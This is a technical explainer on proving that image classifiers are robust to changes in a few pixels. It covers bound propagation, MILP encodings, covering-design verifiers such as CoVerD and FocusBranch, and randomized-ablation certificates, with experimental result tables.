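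A unit can add error even if none of the pixels it reads have changed. With a budget of one, the upper line for the first unit gives 5.52 at the original input, although the true output is 3.95. Each unit's range has to allow for the pixel that would affect that unit most, which can differ from unit to unit. In a convolutional network, each first-layer unit reads only a small patch of the image, so one changed pixel reaches only a few units. But bound propagation has to widen the range of every unit whose patch could contain the change. This may partly explain why the convolutional networks did so much worse than the fully connected one.

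### What the hull itself rules out

Better lines around each ReLU would not remove all the looseness. A linear function has the same minimum and maximum over the allowed inputs as over their convex hull, so every range in the calculation is valid over the whole hull. A successful pass therefore proves that no point in the hull flips the decision, including points where many pixels change partially. If one of those points does flip it, the pass fails even when no allowed input flips the decision.

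In a Vertex Cover network for four vertices, each joined to the other three, any two vertices leave one edge uncovered, so k* is 3. But the hull for a budget of two contains the input (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2), whose fractions add up to 2. At this input, every hidden unit outputs 0 and the margin is −0.5. Therefore, no single pass can certify a budget of two on this network, even though no two changes flip its decision.

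If every pixel of the original image is fully black or white, the fraction is the size of the change. The hull then contains exactly the images within L1 distance k, so a successful pass also certifies the image against L1 changes of up to k. One efficient pass doesn't contradict the NP-hardness of k* because it replaces the L0 problem with a stricter, L1-like one that doesn't require choosing a set of pixels.

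The stricter problem can severely limit the budget that one pass can certify. In the few L1 searches that Carlini and colleagues finished on their ordinary MNIST network, the true minimum averaged 1.73. For a purely black and white image with that L1 minimum, one pass could not certify a budget of two, however accurate the ReLU bounds were. The limit is only approximate for real digits, because they contain some grey pixels, which can change less than black or white ones and so make the hull smaller. The average L1 minimum was much higher on their adversarially trained network. This fits the results for ConvSmall, where a single pass certified 57 images on the adversarially trained version and 36 on the ordinary one.

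### A weak bound inside a stronger verifier

The same calculation works much better when only a limited set of pixels may change. The complete verifier CoVerD divides the image into overlapping sets of pixels so that every combination of k pixels lies inside at least one set. It originally certified each set with a box, which lets all the pixels in the set change together. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen replaced the box with the k largest contributions, so that only k pixels in the set may change. CoVerD can then certify larger sets, so it needs fewer of them.

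They compared the two versions on the first ten test images for each network, at the largest budget that CoVerD had been tested on. Each verifier ran three times per image on eight graphics processors, with a limit of five hours per run. The table gives the old running time divided by the new one.

| Network | Budget | Speed-up on robust images | Speed-up on other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (6×200 PGD) | 4 | 4.68 | 1.38 |
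| MNIST, ConvSmall | 5 | 7.07 | 1.34 |
| MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 6 | 5.89 | 0.85 |
| MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 5 | 3.00 | 0.92 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 3 | 1.24 | none tested |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 5 | 3.17 | 4.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 4 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmallPGD | 3 | 1.45 | 0.97 |

The speed-ups on robust images range from 1.24 to 7.07, with a geometric mean of 3.16. These figures understate the improvement because they leave out images on which the old version ran out of time in all three runs. The new version settled six such images on ConvSmall and ConvSmallPGD, taking about 70 to 170 minutes each on average. Neither version settled a seventh, from Fashion-MNIST.

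The results on non-robust images are less reliable because the time needed to find an adversarial example depends partly on the verifier's random choices. The speed-up of 4.99 comes almost entirely from one Fashion-MNIST image, on which the old version took from 15 to 135 minutes. Where the new version was slower, both versions finished within minutes.

The new bounds take about as long to compute as the old ones, and the theoretical running time of both grows linearly with the number of inputs. On a graphics processor, each thread keeps the k largest drops among its own pixels, and the threads then merge their lists. To save memory, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen store these drops in single precision rather than double. They do not describe how they round the stored values, and the rounding could affect soundness.

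### Choosing better slopes

The slope α of each lower line can be optimized instead of set by a fixed rule. α-CROWN, which Deng and colleagues describe as an option in auto_LiRPA, starts with a set of slopes and adjusts them by gradient ascent to raise the final lower bound. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid line, so the bound is sound at any point in the search. α-CROWN treats the whole set of allowed inputs as a single problem, without dividing it into smaller cases.

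The Vertex Cover networks show how much the slopes can matter. In the ring of five vertices with a budget of two, each hidden unit has a range of −1 to 1, so the common rule sets every slope to 0. The sum of the outputs is then bounded below by 0, and the margin by −0.5, which is too low to certify anything. With every slope at 1, the sum is at least 5 − 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅). This is at least 1 after any two changes, so the margin is at least 0.5. The pass therefore proves that k* is at least 3, which is its true value.

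Sometimes different units need different slopes. In the triangle with one extra vertex attached to each corner, k* is also 3.

| Slopes | Sum before any change | Two largest contributions | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.5 |
| All 1 | 6 | 3 and 3 | −0.5 |
| 0 for the triangle's edges, 1 for the attached edges | 3 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 |

The last row corresponds to the earlier argument that each attached edge needs its own vertex. Setting the other slopes to 0 removes the edges that let one corner count three times, so an optimiser that finds these slopes reproduces that argument. It can't find such a proof for the four vertices that are all joined to one another, because the hull there contains an input that flips the decision.

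In a trained network, each round of optimisation requires another pass, so tighter bounds take more time. Deng and colleagues keep the slopes fixed in their verifier, which computes bounds for many subproblems. They suggest that optimising the slopes could tighten the bound on every subproblem, though each bound would take longer to compute.

### Training a network to be easier to certify

We can also train a network so that its bounds are tight, rather than improve the bounds for a given network. Certified training runs bound propagation on the training images and adjusts the weights to raise the guaranteed lower bound on the margin. The trained network still classifies images in the usual way.

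Deng and colleagues trained five fully connected MNIST networks for L0 with auto_LiRPA's settings for certified training. One of them, afc5, started from the 6×200 PGD network in the tables above, so we can compare that network before and after this training. The next table uses 100 test images. An image counts as flipped if an adversarial example within the budget was known, and as certified if their verifier finished a proof within 30 minutes.

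| Budget | Flipped, before | Flipped, after | Certified, before | Certified, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 11 | 91 of 91 | 89 of 89 |
| 4 | 17 | 20 | 81 of 82 | 80 of 80 |
| 5 | 31 | 30 | 47 of 68 | 61 of 70 |
| 6 | 40 | 40 | 13 of 59 | 29 of 60 |

The number of images the attack flipped hardly changed, so there is little sign that the training made the network more robust to it. But the training did make robustness easier to prove, and with a budget of six, the verifier certified more than twice as many images as before. Accuracy did not fall on this small sample of 100 images. The original network classified 99 correctly and the retrained one classified all 100.

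These certificates come from bound propagation combined with a search over smaller cases, so they don't show how well a single pass would do after training. There is a hint in the results for afc4, a smaller network that Deng and colleagues trained with auto_LiRPA's own script. It has 384 hidden units, compared with 1,000 in afc5. With a budget of three, their verifier certified all 89 remaining images in under a tenth of a second each on average, which suggests that it seldom had to divide the problem very far. With a budget of six, it still certified 49 of 61. The network's small size probably helped too, because fewer hidden units add less error to the bounds.

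## How do complete verifiers divide up the remaining combinations?

When one pass of bound propagation fails, the image may still be robust. A complete verifier divides the allowed changes into smaller groups until it has proved every group safe or found an adversarial example. The groups can differ in which hidden units are active, which pixels may change, or both.

### Leaving the division to a solver

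The most direct approach writes the whole problem as a mixed-integer linear programme (MILP) and hands it to a general-purpose solver. For a greyscale pixel with original value x\*, a binary variable b decides whether the pixel may change:

x\* − b · x\* ≤ x ≤ x\* + b · (1 − x\*).

If b is 0, both sides equal x\* and the pixel keeps its value. If b is 1, the pixel can take any value from 0 to 1. A colour pixel uses the same b for all three of its values.

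A hidden unit whose weighted sum z can be negative or positive needs a binary variable too. If z lies between l and u, the output y has to satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u · a, y ≤ z − l · (1 − a).

These conditions force y to equal z when a = 1 and 0 when a = 0. This encoding of the ReLU comes from Tjeng and colleagues. A unit whose range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no binary variable.

To check a fixed budget with the programme, we require the b's to add up to at most k and minimise the margin. To compute k\* directly, we instead require the margin to be at most 0 and minimise the sum of the b's.

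The solver first lets every binary variable take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear programme. Each b must then be at least the fraction of the available distance that its pixel has moved, so the relaxed pixel constraints describe exactly Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's convex hull. The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value, sets it to 0 in one subproblem and 1 in the other, and solves both.

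For example, in the Vertex Cover network for four vertices, each joined to the other three, k\* is 3, but no single pass of bound propagation can certify a budget of two.

| Subproblem | Smallest sum of the b's after relaxing | Lower bound on k\* |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing fixed | 1.83 | 2 |
| Input 1 may not change | 2.5 | 3 |
| Input 1 may change | 2.25 | 3 |

The number of changes is a whole number, so we can round each sum up. Changing any three inputs flips the decision, so after the first relaxation the minimum is either 2 or 3. One split raises the lower bound to 3 in both subproblems, so the minimum is 3.

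The solver is an anytime method because it still gives valid bounds if stopped early. The best adversarial example found so far gives an upper bound, and the lowest relaxed value among the unfinished subproblems gives a lower bound. Unlike the grid search of Ruan and colleagues, the relaxation covers every value a pixel can take, so its lower bound needs no Lipschitz constant, though it does depend on the solver's numerical accuracy.

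On real networks the range can stay wide for a long time. A 28 × 28 image needs 784 binary variables for the pixels, plus one for every hidden unit that can switch on or off. When any pixel may change, most units have wide ranges, so the relaxation is inaccurate and the solver has to split more often.

Deng and colleagues tested such a programme with the commercial solver Gurobi on budgets of three to six pixels. Gurobi verified no images on the convolutional networks. On six fully connected networks, it verified 1,245 of the 1,817 cases with no known adversarial example, in 58.7 seconds on average. Their own verifier, FocusBranch, verified 1,599 of the same 1,817 cases in 44.6 seconds on average, even though its average includes harder cases.

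### Covering many small sets with a few larger ones

If no change to pixels 1, 2 and 3 flips the decision, then no change to pixels 1 and 2 alone does either. A proof for a larger set therefore also covers every smaller set inside it. A covering design is a collection of larger sets, called blocks, chosen so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block.

Suppose an image has seven pixels and the budget is two. There are 21 pairs, but these seven blocks contain all of them:

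123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347, 356.

This arrangement is called the Fano plane. Each block contains three pairs and no pair appears twice, so no smaller set of three-pixel blocks could cover all 21 pairs. If a verifier can prove all seven blocks safe, it needs seven checks instead of 21. If one block fails, the verifier can check its three pairs separately, for a total of ten checks.

Shapira, Avneri and Drachsler-Cohen built the verifier Calzone on this idea and presented it at SPLASH (2023), a conference on programming languages and software. For each block, Calzone lets all the pixels in the block range freely and holds the others fixed. The allowed images then form a box, so an ordinary verifier for boxes can check them. The procedure is as follows:

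1. Cover all the pixels of the image with blocks of one size.
2. Check the box for each block with bound propagation.
3. If a block fails, cover it with smaller blocks, again so that every set of k pixels inside it lies in one of them, and check those.
4. If a block of exactly k pixels fails, solve it with a MILP.

The programme in step 4 is much easier to solve than the one for the whole image. It has no pixel variables, because the k pixels are already chosen, and most hidden units have narrower ranges, so fewer of them need a binary variable. The solver either finds an adversarial example, which ends the search, or proves the block safe.

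If verification fails on a block, the image may still be robust. The box lets every pixel in the block change at once, so the box for a 50-pixel block can contain an adversarial example with 50 changes even if no five changes can flip the decision. Bound propagation can also fail on a box that contains no adversarial example.

The main decision is how large to make the blocks. Large blocks cover more sets but fail more often, and a failed check is wasted time. Calzone samples blocks of each size to estimate how long a check takes and how often it succeeds. In outline, if a check on a block of s pixels takes time c(s) and succeeds with probability p(s), the expected time to settle the block is

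E(s) = c(s) + (1 − p(s)) · min N(s, r) · E(r),

where the minimum runs over all smaller sizes r, and N(s, r) is the number of blocks of size r needed to cover the original one. Starting from blocks of k pixels and working upwards, dynamic programming finds the best size to split into at every stage.

According to Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, Calzone outperforms verification with a MILP alone.

### Blocks of different sizes

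Good coverings of hundreds of pixels are hard to find, and Calzone makes this harder by requiring all blocks in a covering to be the same size. Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues drop this requirement in *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024). Their verifier, CoVerD, starts from a known covering of a larger set and removes the points it doesn't need.

If the image has five pixels instead of seven, for example, we can delete points 6 and 7 from the Fano plane. This leaves the blocks 123, 145, 1, 24, 25, 34 and 35. All ten pairs of the remaining points are still covered, because any two that shared a block before the deletion still share it. But the blocks now have different sizes, and the block containing only point 1 is unnecessary.

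For real images, suitable coverings come from finite geometry, in which a space has a limited number of points. For a budget of five, each point has six coordinates from a number system with q elements, and a block consists of all points that satisfy one linear equation. Any five points share a block, because the equation has six coefficients and holding at five points imposes only five conditions on them. We can assign the 784 pixels of a digit to different points and ignore the remaining points.

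| Elements in the number system (q) | Number of blocks | Average pixels per block |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,365 | 196 |
| 7 | 19,608 | 112 |
| 9 | 66,430 | 87 |
| 16 | 1,118,481 | 49 |
| 32 | 34,636,833 | 24.5 |

With q = 16, about 1.1 million blocks cover all 2.4 × 10¹² sets of five pixels. If every block had exactly 49 pixels, any covering would need at least 1,329,024 blocks, by Schönheim's lower bound. Varying the block size reduces the number of blocks needed because the number of five-pixel sets in a block grows much faster than its size. A block of 49 pixels contains 1.9 million such sets, while one of 60 contains 5.5 million.

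The verifier still has to choose among the candidate coverings, and building them all first would take a lot of time and memory. CoVerD instead predicts each covering's distribution of block sizes from formulas for the mean and variance. In the geometric coverings, every point lies in the same number of blocks, and every pair of points lies together in some other fixed number of blocks. These two numbers determine the mean and variance, whichever points the pixels use. With q = 16, for example, the standard deviation is just under 7, so most blocks have between 35 and 63 pixels. CoVerD then estimates the total time for each covering from the predicted sizes and the sampled success rates and running times.

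CoVerD then generates the chosen covering block by block during verification. This uses little memory and lets several processors work through different parts of the covering at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report that CoVerD still sometimes calls its box verifier about a million times for one image.

Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues report that CoVerD achieves average speed-ups of up to 5.1 times over Calzone. CoVerD also handles larger budgets, reaching six pixels on one MNIST network. Replacing its box bound with a bound based on the k largest contributions later made it about three times faster on robust images.

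### Fixing only some of the changed pixels

Each block in CoVerD must contain all the changed pixels. This works well when large blocks pass verification, but otherwise the number of blocks grows quickly. FocusBranch, the verifier from Deng and colleagues, also allows groups in which only some of the changed pixels must come from a given set.

A group, called a node, consists of a focus set S and a level l. It contains every image with at most k changed pixels, of which at most k − l lie outside S. If the attacker changes exactly k pixels, at least l of them must lie inside S. For example, in an eight-pixel image with k = 4, S = {1, 3, 7, 8} and l = 2, the attacker may change pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6, because only 5 and 6 lie outside S, but not pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7, because 2, 4 and 5 lie outside S.

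At level 0 with an empty focus set, a node contains every change within the budget, and its bound is the single-pass bound computed from the k largest contributions. At level k, all the changes must lie inside S, so the node is one of CoVerD's blocks. FocusBranch can use any level in between. For a 28 × 28 image and a budget of five, the nodes that fix specific pixels are as follows.

| Level | Changes in each node | Number of such nodes |
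|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any five pixels | 1 |
| 1 | One given pixel and any four others | 784 |
| 2 | Two given pixels and any three others | 306,936 |
| 5 | Five given pixels | 2.4 × 10¹² |

If all 784 nodes at level 1 are safe, the image is robust to every change of five pixels, and the verifier doesn't need to check the trillions of sets at level 5.

FocusBranch splits a failed node in one of two ways, depending on whether its focus set has more pixels than the level requires. If it does, Deng and colleagues call the node a super node, and FocusBranch covers its focus set with smaller ones while keeping the level the same. For example, the node with focus set {1, 3, 7, 8} and level 2 splits into nodes with focus sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8}, which together contain all six pairs from the original set.

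A node is concrete if its focus set has exactly as many pixels as its level. FocusBranch splits a concrete node by adding one more pixel to the focus set. In an eight-pixel image, the node with focus set {1, 3} and level 2 splits into six nodes at level 3, one for each remaining pixel. At level k, no more pixels can be added, so a failed concrete node goes to the MILP solver.

The verifier can skip many of the new concrete nodes. Suppose it has proved 684 of the 784 nodes at level 1 safe and failed on the other 100. Any set of changes that includes one of the 684 safe pixels is already covered, so at level 2 the verifier only has to check pairs from the remaining 100 pixels, which is 4,950 of the 306,936 possible pairs. In general, FocusBranch skips a concrete node if removing one of its pixels gives a node it has already proved safe.

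Bunel and colleagues used a similar method in 2024 to verify networks that reconstruct signals with few non-zero entries. They also add one position at a time, but fix every skipped position at zero so that no combination appears twice. Deng and colleagues point out that fixing skipped positions would make some bounds slightly tighter but would prevent most of the pruning, because a safe node would no longer cover every set that contains its pixels.

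### The bound for one node

FocusBranch bounds a linear function over a node by taking the l largest contributions inside the focus set, then the k − l largest among all remaining pixels. Suppose the contributions in the eight-pixel example are as follows.

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the focus set | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
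| Largest possible drop | 3 | 9 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Without the node's restriction, changing pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 could lower the function by 9 + 8 + 6 + 5 = 28. But all four lie outside the focus set, where the node allows only two changes. FocusBranch first takes pixels 1 and 7 from the focus set, then pixels 2 and 4 from the rest. These changes could lower the function by 3 + 2 + 9 + 8 = 22, so the lower bound improves by 6.

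This choice is always optimal. Contributions are never negative, so some optimal set uses the whole budget and has at least l pixels in the focus set. If that set is missing one of the l focus-set pixels with the largest contributions, we can swap it in for a focus-set pixel outside those l without lowering the total. Once all l are included, the other k − l can be any remaining pixels, so taking those with the largest contributions is best.

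FocusBranch uses the same calculation for the ranges of all the hidden units, which also makes the lines around each ReLU more accurate. For example, in the network for four mutually joined vertices with a budget of two, there is a node where input 1 and at most one other input may change. The hidden unit for vertices 2 and 3 outputs max(0, 1 − x₂ − x₃). Only one of its two inputs can change, so its weighted sum never falls below 0 and the unit is linear throughout the node. The same is true for the units that join 2 to 4 and 3 to 4.

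The outputs of these three units add up to 3 − 2(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), which is at least 1 when only one of the three inputs changes. The other three units never output a negative number. The margin is therefore at least 0.5, and the node is safe. By symmetry, so are the nodes for inputs 2, 3 and 4. These four quick checks prove that k\* is at least 3, even though the convex hull of all the allowed changes contains an input that flips the decision.

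### Choosing where to start

The best starting level depends on the network and the image, so FocusBranch begins by sampling nodes of different sizes at every level, measuring how often they pass and how long each check takes. For each level, it uses dynamic programming, as Calzone does, to plan how to shrink the focus sets. It then adds the estimated time for concrete nodes at higher levels and starts at the level with the lowest predicted total.

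The last estimate is rough. It assumes that the number of concrete nodes left at level l is

C(n, l) · (1 − p)²,

where p is the share of sampled concrete nodes at the level below that passed. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is not accurate and keep it because it works in practice. A poor estimate can make the verifier slow, but it can't make a proof invalid.

On fully connected networks, 1,372 of the 1,599 verified cases started below level k, compared with only 16 of 1,200 on convolutional networks. In a convolutional network, many of the linear functions in the calculation depend on just a few pixels, because each unit reads a small patch. If a node leaves even one change free to fall anywhere, each function's bound is computed as if that change falls on one of the few pixels the function depends on. Requiring all the changes to lie in a block often rules out these pixels,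 so the bounds are much tighter.

Both ways of splitting help when a network suits neither extreme. On afc5, the fully connected network that Deng and colleagues retrained from the 6×200 PGD network, FocusBranch verified 61 of 70 cases at a budget of five, compared with 56 when it always started at level k and 49 when it used only concrete nodes.

### Proofs that depend on a solver

Deng and colleagues prove that any image FocusBranch reports as verified is robust, provided that the MILP solver is sound. They also prove that FocusBranch will eventually verify every robust image, provided that the solver is both sound and complete.

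The first theorem holds because the nodes produced by a split together contain exactly the same images as the original node, so if they are all safe, the original is safe too. The second holds because every split either shrinks the focus set or raises the level, and neither can continue forever. The process must therefore end at nodes with k specific pixels, which the solver can settle. Completeness does not limit how long this takes, and for a budget of five the solver could have to solve trillions of programmes.

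FocusBranch used the solver in only 206 of its 2,799 successful proofs, or 7.4%. When Deng and colleagues replaced the solver, Gurobi, with α,β-CROWN, a complete verifier that splits on the hidden units, verification was about ten times slower on the one small network they tried.

The theorems also apply to the algorithm rather than its code, so they cannot reveal coding errors. Deng and colleagues found that auto_LiRPA, whose method for L0 is sound, reported some images as verified despite known adversarial examples within the budget. Its code assumes that every input lies between 0 and 1, but some of the networks take inputs on a different scale.

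### How many images the verifiers settle

The largest comparison so far covers 13 networks, six fully connected and seven convolutional, with 384 to 34,688 hidden units. For 11 of them, Deng and colleagues used 100 images and budgets of three to six pixels. For the other two, the largest MNIST network and the only CIFAR-10 network, they used ten images and a budget of three pixels. Each verifier had 30 minutes per image, or an hour for the largest network, on a machine with four graphics processors.

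Before verification, they ran σ-zero on every network except the CIFAR-10 one, because there it would have counted individual numbers instead of pixels. They excluded every image with a known adversarial example within the budget, from σ-zero or any other source. Some of the remaining candidates may not be robust, so even a perfect verifier might not certify them all.

FocusBranch verified 2,799 of 3,189 candidates. The table compares it with the faster version of CoVerD, which uses the k largest contributions.

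| Budget | Candidates | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by the faster CoVerD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 950 |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 782 |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 375 |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 131 |

At three pixels, the verifiers differ little except in speed. At five, FocusBranch verified 266 more images than the faster version of CoVerD, and the original CoVerD verified only 100. That low number is partly due to the time limit, which was shorter than the five hours per image allowed in CoVerD's own experiments.

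On fully connected networks, the faster CoVerD verified 1,235 cases over the four budgets, slightly fewer than the plain MILP's 1,245. Coverings made a much greater difference on convolutional networks, where the MILP verified nothing.

FocusBranch's advantage also has different causes on the two types of network. It checks many nodes at once on each graphics processor, which the faster CoVerD can't do. To separate this from the effect of the algorithm, Deng and colleagues repeated the tests at budgets of five and six with one processor and one node at a time. (For the two networks tested only at three pixels, they kept that budget.)

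| Networks | Verified by FocusBranch | Verified by the faster CoVerD | Speed-up on cases both verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 292 | 197 | 5.5 |
| Convolutional | 140 | 155 | 1.1 |

The lower starting levels save a lot of work on fully connected networks. But on convolutional networks, FocusBranch nearly always starts at level k, where the two verifiers work in essentially the same way, and most of its lead in the main tests came from checking nodes in batches.

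Small differences in these results mean little. When Deng and colleagues repeated the single-processor test on afc5 with a budget of five, the number of images verified rose from 15 to 18 for FocusBranch and fell from 18 to 12 for the faster CoVerD, reversing their order. They attribute this mainly to noise in the timings that both verifiers use to plan. A later version of FocusBranch smooths the timing estimates and chose the same plan every time in their tests.

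### The gap between attacks and proofs

The same experiments show how often known attacks and proofs leave k\* undecided. The 11 networks tested at all four budgets classified 1,058 images correctly, counting each image once per network. The next table divides these cases into those with a known adversarial example within the budget, those that FocusBranch certified, and the rest.

| Budget | Flipped | Certified | Undecided |
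|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

At a budget of three pixels, every image without a known adversarial example turned out to be robust, so the searches had missed no vulnerable images. This doesn't show that σ-zero alone would find them all, because complete verifiers found some of the known examples.

For many images, the results give the exact value of k\*. Raising the budget from three pixels to four flips 91 more cases. All of these were certified at three pixels, so their k\* is exactly 4. Another 109 cases flip at a budget of five. Only ten cases were undecided at four, so k\* is exactly 5 for at least 99 of the 109.

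At six pixels, more than a quarter of the cases are undecided, and the share depends strongly on the network.

| Network, with a budget of six | Flipped | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected (6×200 PGD) | 40 | 13 | 46 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 34 | 49 | 15 |
| MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 32 | 55 | 7 |
| MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 31 | 41 | 27 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 38 | 18 | 27 |
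| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 39 | 4 | 43 |

Longer runs would settle some of the undecided cases. FocusBranch's search does little to find adversarial examples that other searches missed, because it finishes each level before starting the next and so reaches the MILP solver late. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend running an attack first.

The share of candidates verified falls sharply as the pixel budget grows. On the Fashion-MNIST ConvMedPGD network, FocusBranch verified all 68 candidates at three pixels, 54 of 60 at four, 32 of 54 at five and 4 of 47 at six. A larger budget adds many more sets of pixels and loosens the bounds, so more nodes fail and each failure leads to more new nodes.

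Network size and colour limit the method further. On the largest MNIST network, FocusBranch verified eight of nine candidates at three pixels. Seven took between 5 and 11 minutes, and the eighth took 52 minutes. On CIFAR-10, it verified four of five candidates at three pixels, which contain nine changeable numbers in a colour image. In both cases, the bounds were so loose that the verifier relied heavily on the MILP solver. Nobody in this line of work has reported certificates of this kind for ImageNet photographs, although researchers routinely run sparse attacks on them.

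## Does changing the classifier make certification easier?

Complete verifiers certify a fixed network, and so far they have worked only on small networks and for changes to a few pixels. If we can replace the network, we can choose a classifier whose robustness is easy to prove. One option is to classify the same input many times, using only some of its pixels each time, and take a vote. A changed pixel can affect only the votes that use it, so if the winning class leads by enough votes, changing up to the allowed number of pixels cannot flip the decision.

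### Voting on mostly blank images

The idea comes from work on other distances. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) describes how smoothing turns any base classifier into a new one that is certifiably robust in L2. The new classifier adds random noise to many copies of an input and returns the label that the base classifier gives most often. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, adapt this to L0 by blanking out pixels instead of adding noise:

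1. Choose s of the image's d pixels at random, keep them, and blank out all the others.
2. Classify the result with a network trained on such images.
3. Repeat this many times, typically 10,000, and return the most common label.

Levine and Feizi represent a grey value v by the pair (v, 1 − v) and a blank pixel by (0, 0), so that a blank pixel differs from a black one, which is (0, 1).

Suppose an attacker changes r pixels. If none of them is among the s pixels kept in a copy, that copy is the same as before and so is its vote. There are C(d, s) ways to choose the kept pixels, and C(d − r, s) of them avoid all the changes. The attack can therefore affect at most a fraction

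Δ = 1 − C(d − r, s)/C(d, s)

of the copies. In the worst case, every affected copy used to vote for the winning label and now votes for the same rival. The winner's share falls by at most Δ, so a label with a share above 1/2 + Δ keeps its majority.

For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels. If each random copy keeps 75 of them, the first changed pixel is missing from a copy with probability 949/1,024, the second is missing with probability 948/1,023 if the first is missing, and so on. All five of five changed pixels are missing with probability 0.683, so Δ is about 0.317. A label with more than 81.7% of the votes is therefore safe against changes to any five pixels.

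This calculation doesn't depend on the network's size or structure, or on which pixels the attacker picks. But it limits how many pixels we can certify. No share exceeds 1, so Δ must be below 1/2, and r can't exceed roughly 0.69 · d/s even if every copy votes the same way. The table gives this limit next to some of Levine and Feizi's 2019 results. In their median, a misclassified image counts as a failure at every budget.

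| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy | Median certified pixels | Limit for a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25 | 93.1% | 5 | 21 |
| MNIST | 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| MNIST | 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4% | 6 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 | 78.3% | 7 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 | 85.2% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8% | 0 | 69 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 | 34 |
| ImageNet | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 | 17 |

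Keeping fewer pixels raises the limit, but it also makes the base network less accurate, so the winning label gets fewer votes. On ImageNet, misclassified images pull the median down. Among the images certified for the correct label, the medians are 63, 33 and 16 pixels, all close to the limit. The votes on these images are nearly unanimous, so the certificates could grow much larger only if the base network could classify images accurately from fewer pixels.

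### How far the count falls short

The majority rule is stricter than necessary when there are many classes. Suppose we keep 50 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, and the winner has 60% of the votes and the runner-up 10%. The majority rule requires Δ to be below 0.1, which certifies two pixels. But the winner stays ahead as long as its lead exceeds 2Δ, because each affected copy can move one vote from the winner to the runner-up. The lead here is 0.5, so Δ only has to be below 0.25, which certifies five pixels. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) counts votes in the same way to bound how many groups of features an attacker has to affect.

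Levine and Feizi prove both rules but use the majority rule in their experiments. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations*, estimate each label's share separately and use the lead instead. For changes of up to five pixels, this raises certified accuracy (the percentage of images that are correctly classified and certified) from 61.0% to 63.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.6% to 60.8% on ImageNet.

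Jia and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the lead rule using only the vote shares. Under mild conditions, for any number of changes larger than the rule certifies, the top class would lose its lead or tie under some base classifier with the same shares. A particular base classifier can still be much more robust than this worst case.

Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, measured the difference for a related method that replaces pixels with random values. On MNIST digits converted to pure black and white, an attacker can only flip pixels, so the researchers could try every set of one or two changes.

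| Changed pixels | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under exhaustive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 77.4% | 92.6% |

With two changes allowed, the certificate fails to certify about 15% of the images even though no such changes flip their labels. For larger budgets, we can compare the certificate only with attacks. Levine and Feizi used a gradient-free attack on their MNIST classifier that keeps 45 pixels. The attack needed a median of 31 changes, while the median certificate was 8, so the true median of k* could be anywhere from 9 to about 31.

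Knowing the structure of the base classifier helps with certification. Lee and colleagues smoothed a decision tree that tests each coordinate at most once, using data that describe molecules by 1,024 chemical features. The vote shares can then be calculated by working up the tree, and dynamic programming finds the worst change exactly. The exact worst-case probability of the predicted class differed from the general bound by an average of 0.358 when one feature changed and 0.402 when two changed.

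### Noise for images and for sparse data

Replacing pixels with random values works less well than blanking them out (ablation). On MNIST, Lee and colleagues' random-value method certifies a median of 4 changed pixels, half as many as ablation. On ImageNet, it certifies a change to one colour value of one pixel, while ablation certifies changes to 16 whole pixels.

Levine and Feizi's explanation is that a network can detect which pixels are blank but can't distinguish a random value from an original one. They compare the two methods on an ImageNet-sized input, keeping about a tenth of the values in each. If all images were equally likely, an ablated copy would carry about 116,000 bits of information about the original, and a noisy copy about 51,000.

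Both methods treat all values of a coordinate alike, which causes trouble when most coordinates are 0. In a graph, for example, each possible edge is a coordinate, and most possible edges don't exist. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) gives the example of Cora-ML, a dataset with 2,810 nodes and an average of six edges per node. Flipping each coordinate with a probability of only 1% adds about 28 random edges per node and destroys the graph's structure. Yet this noise level allows almost no certification, because the winning label needs about 99.5% of the votes to be certified against even one change.

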